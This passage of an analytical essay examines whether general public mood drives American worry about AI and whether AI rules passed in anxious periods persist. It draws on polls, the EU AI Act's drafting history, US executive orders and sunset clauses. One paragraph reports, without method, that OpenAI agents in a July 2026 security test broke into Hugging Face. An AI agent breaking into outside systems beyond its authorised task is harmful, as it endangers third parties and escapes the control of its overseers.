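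Other surveys had different results for 2026. Pew's measure of concern rose slightly between June 2025 and June 2026, and Gallup found a clear increase in workers' fear for their own jobs. If Chapman's figures are right, both increases happened while Americans were becoming less fearful in general.

Chapman's wider survey results also show that Americans became more fearful well before ChatGPT. In 2015, according to Chapman University (2024), corrupt officials were the only fear shared by more than half of respondents. By 2018 all of the top ten fears were that common, and in 2026 six of the top ten were.

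Marketplace reports that people were more hopeful than afraid about new clean energy sources and life-extending medicine, but more afraid than hopeful about companies monitoring employees, genetically engineered babies, and romance with AI. A general fear of technology doesn't explain these results. Similarly, in European surveys of the 1990s, people turned against genetically modified food but stayed optimistic about solar energy.

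One of the new questions also mixes two subjects, AI and politics. Someone who fears AI "harming the political process" may be thinking about faked videos, or may mostly distrust politicians, who top the list of fears every year. If more people gave that answer during a bitter election, they could be worried about the election. Questions about AI in medicine or transport would better show whether political anxiety carries over to AI.

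### The parties change places

When a party loses the presidency, its supporters usually become gloomier about the country, while the winner's supporters become more optimistic. After the November 2024 election, Democrats' view of the economy worsened and Republicans' improved. Because both groups still faced the same AI systems, the change of president is a rare chance to see whether mood affects views of AI.

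The gap between the parties in concern about AI reversed between 2021 and 2026. In Pew's survey of November 2021, under a Democratic president, 45% of Republicans and 31% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI. In June 2025, five months into Donald Trump's second term, the figures were 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats. By June 2026, Roser reports, they were 49% of Republicans and 56% of Democrats.

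Concern had therefore risen by 25 points among Democrats since 2021 but by only 4 among Republicans. If everything new about AI affected both parties equally, and the change of president raised concern among Democrats by as much as it lowered it among Republicans, then AI added about 14.5 points in each party, while the change of president added about 10.5 among Democrats and subtracted about 10.5 among Republicans. These opposite shifts would almost cancel out nationally, which is why they don't show up in the overall figures.

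This is the largest effect in the data that mood might explain, but distrust of the new government is a strong alternative explanation. The Trump administration revoked the previous government's main order on AI safety in its first week, worked closely with leading technology companies, and opposed state regulation of AI. A Democrat who trusted the previous government to restrain AI companies, but does not trust this one, is responding to something relevant to AI. In the terms used for BSE, this is distrust of a regulator, and it need not involve gloom carried over from other matters. Party leaders may also have told their supporters what to think.

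The three surveys can't show whether the gap started to close before the presidency changed. Comparing the parties' views on a subject that no president controls would help to separate general mood from politics. If Democrats also became more worried than Republicans about asteroids in 2025, that would suggest a change in general mood.

The size of the partisan gap now depends on the question. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans considered the risks of AI very serious. The 24-point gap between Democrats and Republicans is more than three times the gap in Pew's survey. The parties may disagree more about how serious the danger is than about whether AI is worrying. Still, the Associated Press account of an October poll describes worry about AI as crossing party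 lines.

### Workers, the young and people who use AI

Economic anxiety and anxiety about AI overlap most clearly in workers' fear of losing their own jobs. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports that 27% of American workers worried that technology could make their jobs obsolete, up seven percentage points in a year.

Gallup had recorded an earlier rise of the same size, from 15% in August 2021 to 22% in August 2023. Consumer sentiment was about 70 in both months, so general economic gloom does not explain that rise well. Gloom could explain the later rise to 27%, which followed the steep fall in sentiment during 2025. But as with the Latin American research on pessimism and automation, workers who expected layoffs may simply have had good reason to worry more.

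Young adults' views of AI have changed more than those of the public as a whole. According to Pew data reported by TechRadar, the share of people under 30 who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 31% in 2021 to 55% in 2026, while the share who were more excited fell from 25% to 11%. They went from being less worried than the average American to slightly more worried. Young people lived through the same inflation and wars as other Americans, but they are more likely to be looking for a first job, and they use AI a lot.

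It is doubtful that using AI calms people down. In the 2026 Chapman survey, 46% of people who used AI at least weekly feared that it would harm politics, compared with 55% of those who never used it. According to カラパイア, the economist Seth Benzell thinks fear may decline over time because use is growing quickly. On the survey's figures, that decline would be modest at most. Even if using AI caused the whole difference, turning every non-user into a weekly user would reduce the share of them who are afraid by only nine percentage points. Using AI may cause none of the difference, since people who like a technology are more likely to take it up.

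The history since 2022 also gives little support to the theory that people worry less about a technology as they use it more. Quinnipiac summarised its March 2026 poll as showing that Americans' use of AI was increasing while their views of it soured. Pew's measure of concern stayed level after August 2023, even though use grew enormously. Britain's calm acceptance of mobile phones is a poor guide to AI, because phone users got the benefit and bore most of the supposed risk. Someone who finds a chatbot useful can still fear its effects on elections or other people's jobs, and giving up the chatbot would not prevent those effects.

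### Anxious countries and calm ones

National moods also differ at any one time, so one might expect people in more anxious countries to be warier of AI. Concern about AI varied widely in a 2025 Pew survey of 25 countries. Half of adults in the United States and Italy were more concerned than excited about it, compared with 16% in South Korea, the lowest share in the survey.

South Korea was in political turmoil at the time. In December 2024 its president declared martial law, which lasted several hours, and parliament impeached him. The constitutional court removed him from office in April 2025. South Korea's place at the bottom of the list suggests that political turmoil does not reliably make people more afraid of new technology.

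Koreans might have been even less worried in a quieter year, which is the basic problem with comparing countries. People's attitudes to AI also depend on how rich their country is, how many of them make a living from technology, and how far they trust their government to regulate it. These differences probably matter much more than mood does. Changes within a country are better evidence, because most other things about it stay the same from one year to the next.

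### What else happened to make people worry

AI systems became far more capable between 2021 and 2026, so the rise in public worry could be due to there being more to worry about, rather than to the public's existing mood.

Improvements in AI do not explain Pew's survey results well on their own. Models could do much more in 2026 than in 2023, yet concern was the same in both years. People seem to have reacted when they discovered what AI could do, but their concern changed little as it improved. The wording of Pew's question may partly explain this, however. Someone who was slightly more concerned than excited in 2023 and terrified in 2026 would give the same answer both times. A question that measured degrees of worry might show a steady rise.

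Warnings from the people who build AI are another possible cause of the jump in concern, and their timing fits better. In March 2023 thousands of people, including prominent AI researchers, signed an open letter asking laboratories to pause training the most powerful systems for six months. That May the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Both appeared between the two Pew surveys that recorded the jump.

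AI is unusual in that some of these warnings come from the companies that make it. With British beef and modified soya, official bodies said there was little to fear, and many people had learned to doubt them. Someone who distrusts AI companies can't so easily conclude that the danger is greater than they admit, and some critics dismissed the warnings as advertising. But people who believed the companies could worry about AI without being generally anxious or distrustful.

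The warnings appeared in the same months as GPT-4, a large increase in news coverage, and millions of people's first use of chatbots. National surveys taken eight months apart can't show how much each contributed to the 14-point rise.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a security test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The break-in had high signal value because it suggested that companies could lose control of their systems even during a test. Pew finished its survey in June and Chapman collected its answers in April, so the break-in did not affect either result. It could have influenced the September and October polls, including Quinnipiac's result on human survival and YouGov's on serious risks. Researchers could estimate its effect by comparing answers to the same question from just before and just after July.

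Local disputes over data centres also can't fully explain the fear that AI will harm the environment. That fear was already in or near the top 20 in the Chapman survey, which Marketplace notes took place before opposition to data centres hardened in many communities.

Distrust of the people in charge of AI probably matters as well. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, comments in the Quinnipiac University Poll that Americans are much more worried about people using AI to harm others than about AI itself threatening humans. In the same poll, 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies. People might want such standards because they fear AI, or only because they think companies should not check their own work.

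People could have learned their distrust from an earlier technology. Many Americans believe that social media companies ignored harm to children and elections, and some of the same companies now sell AI. This would closely parallel the case of BSE and modified soya, where the earlier record was also relevant and the institutions were also the same. Researchers could test this by checking whether people who lost trust in those companies before 2022 later became more worried about AI than people who did not.

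### How large an effect of timing the data allow

No study described here isolates the effect of timing on attitudes to AI, and most were not designed to. But the surveys put rough limits on the size of that effect.

Between November 2021 and December 2022, consumer sentiment fell by 8 points and concern about AI rose by 1. The margin of error on Pew's measure of that rise is about 2 points, so a fall in sentiment of this size probably raised concern about AI by no more than 3 points, unless something else was reducing concern at the same time. The Chapman surveys suggest an effect of similar size, with a general rise in fear of about 1 point in 2025. The change of president may have shifted concern among each party's supporters by about 10 points, but some, perhaps most, of that shift was a reaction to AI policy.

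Changes in mood could thus account for a few points of the increase in worry about AI since 2021, but probably not for most of the 14-point jump in 2023, which came as sentiment was improving.

These limits apply to changes in mood, not to its constant level. Americans were more fearful in 2018 than in 2015, and in 2021, before most people had used a chatbot, those worried about AI already outnumbered those excited about it by about two to one. A defender of the premise can argue that two anxious decades, with a financial crisis and a pandemic, had raised worry about AI from the start. If the mood added the same 5 points in every survey, comparing surveys would never reveal it. Nobody asked Pew's question in a calm period, so the argument is hard to support or refute.

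Better evidence could come from long surveys that include questions about AI and happen to be under way when a terrorist attack or a bank failure occurs. Researchers can compare people who answered in the days before the event with people who answered in the days after, because the news has changed but AI has not. They would need to choose an event unrelated to technology and check that the same kinds of people answered before and after it.

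An experiment on question order would be cheaper. A random half of the respondents would answer questions about war and the cost of living before the questions about AI, and the other half afterwards. A difference in their answers about AI would show that thinking about other troubles affects how people judge it. But the experiment would measure only the effect of a brief reminder, and people who have just named the source of their worry may discount it, as respondents did with the weather in Schwarz and Clore's telephone survey.

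Either test would need a large sample. Researchers need about 1,600 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference in a share near 50%. The existing surveys suggest a difference closer to 2 points, which would require about 9,800 people in each group, several times the size of most polls about AI.

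## Whether rules made in fearful periods outlast the fear

A mood that adds only two or three points to public worry about AI matters more if it helps pass a law that stays in force for decades. The fifth premise is that rules made in an anxious period outlast it.

After a scare, the general anxiety, people's attitude to the technology and the rule can each last or fade separately. Fear of beef faded after the BSE crisis, but Europeans' dislike of genetically modified food and the EU laws on it both survived. American fear of recombinant DNA faded, and the safeguards were loosened too. Germany's nuclear phase-out is the clearest example of a rule outlasting the attitude behind it, since most Germans opposed the last closures by the time they happened. Cases where people still dislike the technology are less clear, because the law may simply give them what they want.

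### What the theories predict

In 1972 the economist Anthony Downs described an "issue-attention cycle". Few people notice a problem until something alarms the public, and then people enthusiastically expect a quick solution. They discover what the solution would cost, lose interest, and turn to another problem. Downs expected the original problem to keep getting more attention and effort afterward than it had before the alarm.

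Peters and Hogwood (1985), in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, tested this question using 2,071 occasions between 1933 and 1982 on which the US government created, replaced or abolished a federal organisation. Activity in most policy areas had a clear peak decade. In areas that peaked in the 1940s or 1960s, activity was on average 66% higher after the peak than before it. The government often replaced one agency with another that did similar work.

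The comparison makes the later years look more active than they were, because the "1930s" in the data cover less than seven years and the "1970s" run until mid-1982. The yearly number of changes to welfare organisations still doubled, from about 1.0 before the 1960s to 2.0 afterwards, but the number for transport organisations fell from 2.2 to 1.8. A government can also reorganise an agency without changing any rule, so the study is better evidence about whether official activity lasts than about whether laws do.

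The political scientist Thomas Birkland studied "focusing events", which he defined as sudden, uncommon and harmful events that officials and the public learn about at the same time. He argued that such events put a problem on the agenda and give groups that already wanted change an opportunity to pursue it. His theory predicts a burst of attention after the event, but a new law only if someone is ready to use that attention to push for one.

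Even organised groups may not be enough. *Are Politicians Responsive to Mass Shootings?* (2025) scored the positions of 14,585 American state legislators using more than 15,000 gun bills over 12 years. On average, mass shootings did not disrupt the division between the parties. Some of the five California legislators interviewed wanted to use the moment after a shooting but felt unable to. One said party leaders had threatened a penalty of a million dollars for each tweet that departed from the party line. Fear may have more effect on AI law, because the parties have had less time to settle their positions.

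Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones explain why policy can stay the same for decades and then change suddenly. Governments, like people, can attend to only a few things at once, so they leave most issues to specialists, who make small adjustments. Occasionally an issue reaches the legislature and the front pages, and newcomers rewrite the rules. *Essays on Policy Dynamics* (Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues, 2006) uses American crime policy as an example. In the late 1960s, press coverage, public concern and congressional hearings increased together, while riots were making people feel less secure. Congress passed a major crime law in 1968, and federal spending on crime and justice doubled in real terms between 1969 and 1972. Attention then moved on. The theory predicts that new institutions will remain after attention fades, and that only another burst of attention will change them much.

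In *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein (1999) are more pessimistic about what people believe after a scare. They start from the tendency to judge a danger by how easily examples come to mind. When people hear others express alarm, they take it as evidence and express alarm themselves, which makes the danger come to mind even more easily. Some privately doubt the danger but keep quiet because they want approval. The resulting belief, and the rules based on it, can survive after scientists discredit the original evidence, because no single doubter gains by speaking up. Young people then learn the belief as common knowledge.

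Their main example is Love Canal, a neighbourhood in New York State beside a chemical dump, which became a national scandal in 1978. They say scientists later found the claims of health hazards essentially unfounded, though others dispute this.

Kuran and Sunstein also predict that such a belief can collapse quickly, since a minor shock may encourage hidden doubters to speak. This makes the theory hard to refute, because it can explain a rule's survival by saying that people are hiding their doubts and its end by saying that they have stopped. A proper test would compare what people say in public with what they say anonymously, before anyone knows whether the rule will survive.

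In the 1980s, the economic historian Robert Higgs described a ratchet effect in the growth of government. On his account, the US government gained new powers in the world wars and the Great Depression, then gave up some of them afterwards, but stayed larger than it would have been if it had kept growing as before. Agencies and legal precedents survived each crisis, and people had become used to the government doing more. This account is hard to test because nobody can observe how the government would have grown without the crises. Critics have argued that Higgs's explanation depends on his own political view of what counts as government intrusion.

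### A threshold model

A rule can outlast the fear that produced it. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a legislature passes a rule when more than 60% of people are concerned about a technology, and repeals it only when fewer than 30% are. If concern rises to 70% and then falls to 40%, the rule stays in force.

| Year | Share concerned | Rule in force? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | No |
| 2 | 65% | Yes |
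| 3 | 50% | Yes |
| 4 | 40% | Yes |

People are no more concerned in year 4 than in year 1, but now they have a rule. If the legislature had used 60% as the threshold for both decisions, it would have repealed the rule in year 3. The wider the gap between the thresholds, the more the law depends on past fear rather than present fear.

In the model, a small amount of carry-over matters only when concern peaks just above the threshold. Removing three points of unrelated anxiety from year 2 in the table would leave concern at 62%, and the rule would still pass. If concern had peaked at 62% instead, removing the same three points would have stopped the rule. If peaks of concern about different technologies are spread evenly between 40% and 80%, adding three points takes 3 in 40 of them, or 7.5%, over the threshold. A general mood would therefore rarely decide whether a law passed, but when it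 did, its effect could last for decades.

The theories differ over what happens in year 4. Higgs would expect concern to settle at perhaps 50%, because the crisis changed what people want from government. Kuran and Sunstein would ask whether the 40% who say they are concerned really are. If only 25% are privately concerned, one well-publicised dissent might lead to repeal. Baumgartner and Jones would expect the rule to stay even if concern fell to 20%, because no one in the legislature would be thinking about it.

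### How long a narrow win lasts

The best evidence on whether policies persist comes from close referendums. In *How long do policy changes matter*, the economist Freitas-Groff summarises his study of more than 800 American state policies since 1900, each put to a referendum decided by no more than 2.5 percentage points. Policies that barely passed and policies that barely failed should have been about equally popular and sensible, so later differences between them probably came from the result of the vote.

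A hundred years later, just under 80% of the policies that had narrowly won their votes were in force, compared with just under 40% of those that had narrowly lost, some of which had passed at a later attempt. Winning by a few votes therefore made a lasting difference in roughly 40% of cases. In most of the others, the policy would have had the same status a century later whether it won or lost the vote.

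This supports the claim that rules persist, though most of these policies had nothing to do with a scare. It also helps to choose between the theories. A ratchet in public opinion would require policies to change people's minds or create their own support, and Freitas-Groff found no evidence of either. The best-fitting explanation was that people stopped thinking about the issue after the vote, much as Baumgartner and Jones would expect.

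If rules last because people pay little attention to them, rules about AI may be less durable than most. Freitas-Groff found that policies persisted less when they had more news coverage before the election, directly affected more people, or were likely to attract more interest afterwards. All three descriptions fit AI. Policies that legislators can easily make weaker or stronger, such as taxes, also seemed to persist less.

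The same data show that failures to regulate also persist. A legislature that narrowly rejects a safeguard in a complacent period may go without it for generations. This persistence is a reason to worry about laws made in hopeful periods as well as those made in fearful ones.

### Why repeal is harder than passage

One reason rules are harder to remove than to keep is the number of people who can block a change. The EU can repeal a regulation only if the Commission proposes the repeal and it is approved by Parliament and at least 15 of the 27 governments, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. An American president can veto a repeal, and Congress can override the veto only with a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

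The same vetoes also make rules harder to pass. In the model, an extra veto might raise the upper threshold from 60% to 70% and reduce the lower one from 30% to 20%. Fewer laws would pass in fearful periods, but those that did would last longer.

Once a company has spent money complying with a rule, it has less to gain from repeal. Suppose a rule costs a company €10 million to prepare for and €1 million a year after that. Stopping the rule before it passes would save the company €20 million over ten years. Once the company has prepared, repeal would save it only €10 million over the same length of time. If the rule also keeps out a competitor that would cost the company €1.5 million a year, repeal would leave it €5 million worse off, so it may start defending the rule even if it originally opposed it.

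Other groups benefit from a rule from the start. Auditors and lawyers sell compliance services, and the officials who enforce it know more about it than anyone who wants to abolish it.

A rule can also have effects after its repeal, because skills can disappear while it is in force. A country that bans new reactors for 30 years loses engineers who know how to build them, and lifting the ban does not bring them back. The technology may therefore stay rare long after the fear and the law have gone.

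### The AI Act before and after ChatGPT

The European Union's AI Act is the most important AI law passed since 2022. People often describe its rules for general-purpose AI, which can do many different tasks, as a reaction to ChatGPT. The original draft was built around particular uses, such as sorting job applications. Comparing the successive versions of the Act shows how far the rules were a reaction to ChatGPT.

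| Date | Text | Treatment of general-purpose AI |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | Commission's proposal | No separate rules |
| November 2021 | Council draft | Exempt in itself, unless someone supplies it for a regulated use |
| May 2022 | Council draft | Some duties if it could have a high-risk use |
| November 2022 | Text agreed by EU ambassadors | Similar duties, with details left for later |
| June 2023 | Parliament's position | Separate duties for "foundation models" |
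| December 2023 | Political agreement | Duties for all general-purpose models, and more for the most powerful |

The ambassadors agreed their text on 18 November 2022, 12 days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, although ministers formally adopted it in December. European governments had therefore already decided to regulate general-purpose AI, but the planned rules changed afterwards. Parliament wanted developers to publish summaries of the copyrighted material they had used for training. The final law added a category of models with "systemic risk" and presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations belongs in it. Developers of these models must test them for serious dangers and report serious incidents.

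ChatGPT and its successors probably account for much of that addition. But the concern was about AI itself, so this is weak support for the claim that unrelated anxiety shaped the law. The law's origins don't fit that claim well either. Ursula von der Leyen promised AI legislation in July 2019, before she became Commission president, and the Commission published its policy paper in February 2020, before the pandemic closed most of Europe.

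Anxiety can also make governments want fewer rules. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy argued for replacing binding duties on general-purpose models with codes of conduct, partly because they feared that European developers would fall behind American ones. Binding duties survived despite their opposition.

### Measures that one office could undo

Italy's data protection authority acted against ChatGPT much faster than the EU could. On 30 March 2023 it ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data. It cited a recent leak of users' information, the lack of a legal basis for collecting so much personal data to train the system, and the absence of age checks. OpenAI blocked access from Italy. In April the authority set out its requirements, and the service returned on the 28th after OpenAI added privacy notices, a way to object to the use of personal data, and an age check.

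Italy's 2023 block on ChatGPT lasted four weeks, but it was based on the EU's general data protection law, which had applied since 2018. If alarm about the new technology influenced Italy's data protection authority, it affected how quickly officials used an existing power. The authority had also told OpenAI how to end the block, so no one needed to win a political argument to lift it.

In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order on AI. It required companies that trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations to tell the government about their safety tests. The legal basis for this requirement was the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 at the start of the Korean War. The order is a strong example for Higgs because a president applied a power created in one crisis to a technology that few people in 1950 foresaw.

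President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, less than 15 months after Biden signed it. Some of what it started continued in another form, as Peters and Hogwood would have predicted. In June 2025 the new administration renamed the government's AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and changed its emphasis. New guidance for federal agencies replaced Biden's but kept their chief AI officers and extra safeguards for high-impact uses.

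These measures tended to last longer when more people could block their removal. One authority lifted the Italian block and one president revoked the American order, while changing the AI Act requires action by three EU institutions. But these are only three cases, and the Act is still new.

### Delay and simplification in the EU

The EU amended the AI Act within two years of its entry into force. The Commission proposed the amendments in November 2025, and the final regulation, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, was published on 24 July 2026, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The main change was to delay the rules for high-risk systems. Rules for stand-alone systems, originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, will now apply from 2 December 2027, and rules for high-risk AI built into products will apply from 2 August 2028, according to the trade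 association Leaseurope. High-risk systems include those used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

The amendments tightened some rules while relaxing others, so they don't simply show fear giving way to second thoughts. They prohibited more kinds of AI and gave the EU's AI Office a larger role in enforcement, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, notes in *Digital Omnibus Package on Artificial Intelligence adopted* that the risk-based approach is unchanged.

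The stated reason for the delay was practical. Companies needed technical standards and guidelines to help them turn the legal requirements into working procedures, and Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* says the EU wanted these available before the high-risk rules applied. If that was the real reason, the delay is little evidence of whether Europeans had become less afraid.

A delay can still affect whether a rule lasts. Companies that have not yet paid to comply would save the full cost if the rule were repealed, so a second postponement would face less resistance than a repeal in 2030, after those companies had spent the money and auditors had built businesses on the rules. In the threshold model, the gap opens gradually after a rule takes effect, and the EU has kept it narrow for high-risk systems by delaying when their rules take effect.

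Classifying laws only as kept or repealed also leaves out most of what happened, because legislators can keep a law and change its dates, exceptions or penalties. If we counted only repeals, the AI Act would appear fully persistent, even though its high-risk rules had not yet applied to anyone.

### High worry and looser rules in America

US federal policy on AI became looser in 2025, when about half of Americans were more concerned than excited about the technology. If public fear led directly to law, policy would have become stricter. The change followed an election decided by other issues, and the new president had promised to revoke Biden's executive order on AI.

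Congress did not respond quickly to rising alarm either. In September 2026, *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (McDaniel, 2026) reported that lawmakers were more willing to regulate AI but that the process might be slow. Later that month, *'Dumbfounds us all'* (News From The States, 2026) described warnings of an existential threat to humanity, yet judged that Congress could plausibly pass only a fairly weak measure on electricity costs before the midterm elections.

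State governments were more active. In September 2025 California required developers of the most powerful models to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and New York passed a similar law that year. Two months before California acted, the US Senate had voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. Someone who believes that fear leads to law could cite this as evidence, since public concern could influence states even while the federal government resisted it. But the states that act first have often been the first to regulate other technologies too. Colorado also postponed the broad AI law it passed in 2024 before it took effect.

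In June 2026 two House members, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, proposed a compromise draft that would override state laws on AI development for three years. A safety group said the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

Democrats then won both chambers in the November elections and will take control in January 2027. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach to AI Policy*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) says members of the new Congress want heavy-handed regulation but must get it past a president who prefers a light touch. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (2026), Klaassen, Klonick and Smith expect the mixture of state laws to remain but think a federal standard and tougher oversight are possible.

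A law that passes in 2027 will need the president's signature or broad support from both parties. Either would probably make it more moderate than the new majority wants, and harder to repeal, because a later Congress would need a similar agreement. A future president's order could go further, but the next president could revoke it.

### A rule may last because it works

People may also keep a rule because it is a good one. Nobody complains that fire codes outlasted the fires that prompted them.

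The referendum evidence suggests that merit only partly explains why policies survive. Policies that narrowly lost were probably about as good as those that narrowly won, so if merit alone decided, the losers should eventually have caught up. A century later, the winners were still twice as likely to be in force. Merit may explain why 40% of the losers eventually passed, but something else must explain the gap. The gap doesn't show that the surviving policies were bad, since it is just as likely that voters missed some good ones.

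Judging a particular rule is harder, because a successful rule prevents the harm that would show it was needed. If the EU's testing requirements prevent an AI disaster, Europeans will see several uneventful years, just as they would if there had never been any danger, and may conclude that the requirements were pointless.

The design of a rule affects how easily people can learn whether it is justified. American scientists could continue most recombinant DNA research under the 1976 guidelines, and the results gave the government grounds to relax them. A ban would have produced no such results. The duties on general-purpose models resemble the guidelines in this respect, since developers can release a model but must test it and report incidents. In a few years regulators should have a record that shows whether the duties are justified. If Italy's block on ChatGPT had lasted, regulators would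 have learned very little about how Italians used the chatbot or what harm it did.

### Expiry dates and reviews

A sunset clause ends a law on a fixed date unless the legislature renews it, so a forgotten law lapses instead of staying in force. In the threshold model, the legislature might renew the rule in year 4 only if at least 45% of people were still concerned. With concern at 40%, the rule would end.

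Expiry dates can end useful rules as well as useless ones. Suppose a frightened legislature passes 100 rules, of which 60 are useful and 40 are not. Without expiry dates, all 100 remain, but with them, which rules remain depends on how well the legislature reviews each one.

| How the legislature reviews rules | Useful rules lost | Useless rules removed |
|---|---|---|
| Judges 80% of rules correctly | 12 | 32 |
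| Tosses a coin | 30 | 20 |
| Renews 95% without looking | 3 | 2 |

A careful review is worthwhile unless losing a useful rule does more than two and a half times as much harm as keeping a useless one. A careless review does more harm than good if the two harms are equal, and automatic renewal changes almost nothing.

Legislatures often renew temporary powers automatically. Most powers in the Defense Production Act have expiry dates, and Congress has extended them dozens of times since the Korean War. In November 1974 the British Parliament passed emergency powers against terrorism within days of bombings that killed 21 people in Birmingham. The law had "Temporary" in its title and the powers were to last six months, but Parliament kept renewing or replacing them until it passed a permanent law in 2000. Bombings continued for much of that time, so keeping the powers may have been sensible.

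The USA PATRIOT Act is a more mixed case. Congress passed it six weeks after the attacks of September 2001 and set 16 of its surveillance powers to expire at the end of 2005. After several months of debate and short extensions, it made 14 of them permanent in 2006. The other two kept expiry dates, and one of them was the power the government used to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. Edward Snowden revealed that programme in 2013. When the power next came up for renewal in 2015, Congress ended bulk collection, and it let the power itself expire in 2020. The expiry date gave critics a deadline, but they achieved little until Snowden's leak gave them new evidence.

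Expiry dates work better when the original danger has clearly passed. Britain's Coronavirus Act of 2020 had a two-year limit, and most of its temporary powers had ended by March 2022. The House of Commons had approved their continuation at every six-monthly review, so the time limit and the end of the emergency probably did more to end these powers than the reviews did.

An expiry date can also remove a rule that people still want. In 1994 the US Congress banned many semi-automatic weapons for ten years. It let the ban lapse in 2004, although polls found majority support for keeping it. Because the ban expired automatically, its opponents only had to prevent a vote on renewing it.

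Reviews seem to have more effect when a permanent body conducts them. Since the late 1970s a commission in Texas has examined state agencies on a regular schedule, and legislators must vote to keep each one. They have abolished dozens, though other agencies often took over their duties. The commission has its own staff and takes evidence from the public, so legislators know something about each agency before they vote.

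Kuran and Sunstein would rather prevent bad rules from passing. Besides the cost-benefit tests that Sunstein favours, they recommend scientific review and a congressional committee to compare risks. In the model, these measures raise the upper threshold instead of the lower one. They would stop some useless rules before anyone had paid to comply with them, but they would also delay useful ones, and delay is harmful when a technology changes as quickly as AI.

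The June 2026 draft AI bill already includes a sunset clause that would limit its override of state laws to three years. GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) reports that the bill would also extend a 2015 law on sharing information about cyberattacks until fiscal 2035. Congress let that law lapse for about six weeks in autumn 2025 during a dispute over government spending that had little to do with whether the law worked.

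The AI Act relies on scheduled reviews instead. As passed in 2024, it required the Commission to complete a full evaluation by August 2029, but the EU amended it three years before that date, so the schedule did not prompt the change. Still, evaluations can matter when governments want a reason to act, as with the Commission's 2021 study of gene editing, which led to a new law. The Commission can also adjust the 10²⁵ threshold for powerful models without new legislation, which may be more useful than a review every few years.

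Legislators who set an expiry date cannot control the mood when their successors vote on renewal. If a three-year limit on federal AI law runs out just after a serious accident or during a recession, the renewal vote will have the same timing problem as the original law. Congress could reduce that risk by requiring two votes, a year apart, before abolishing a rule or making it permanent.
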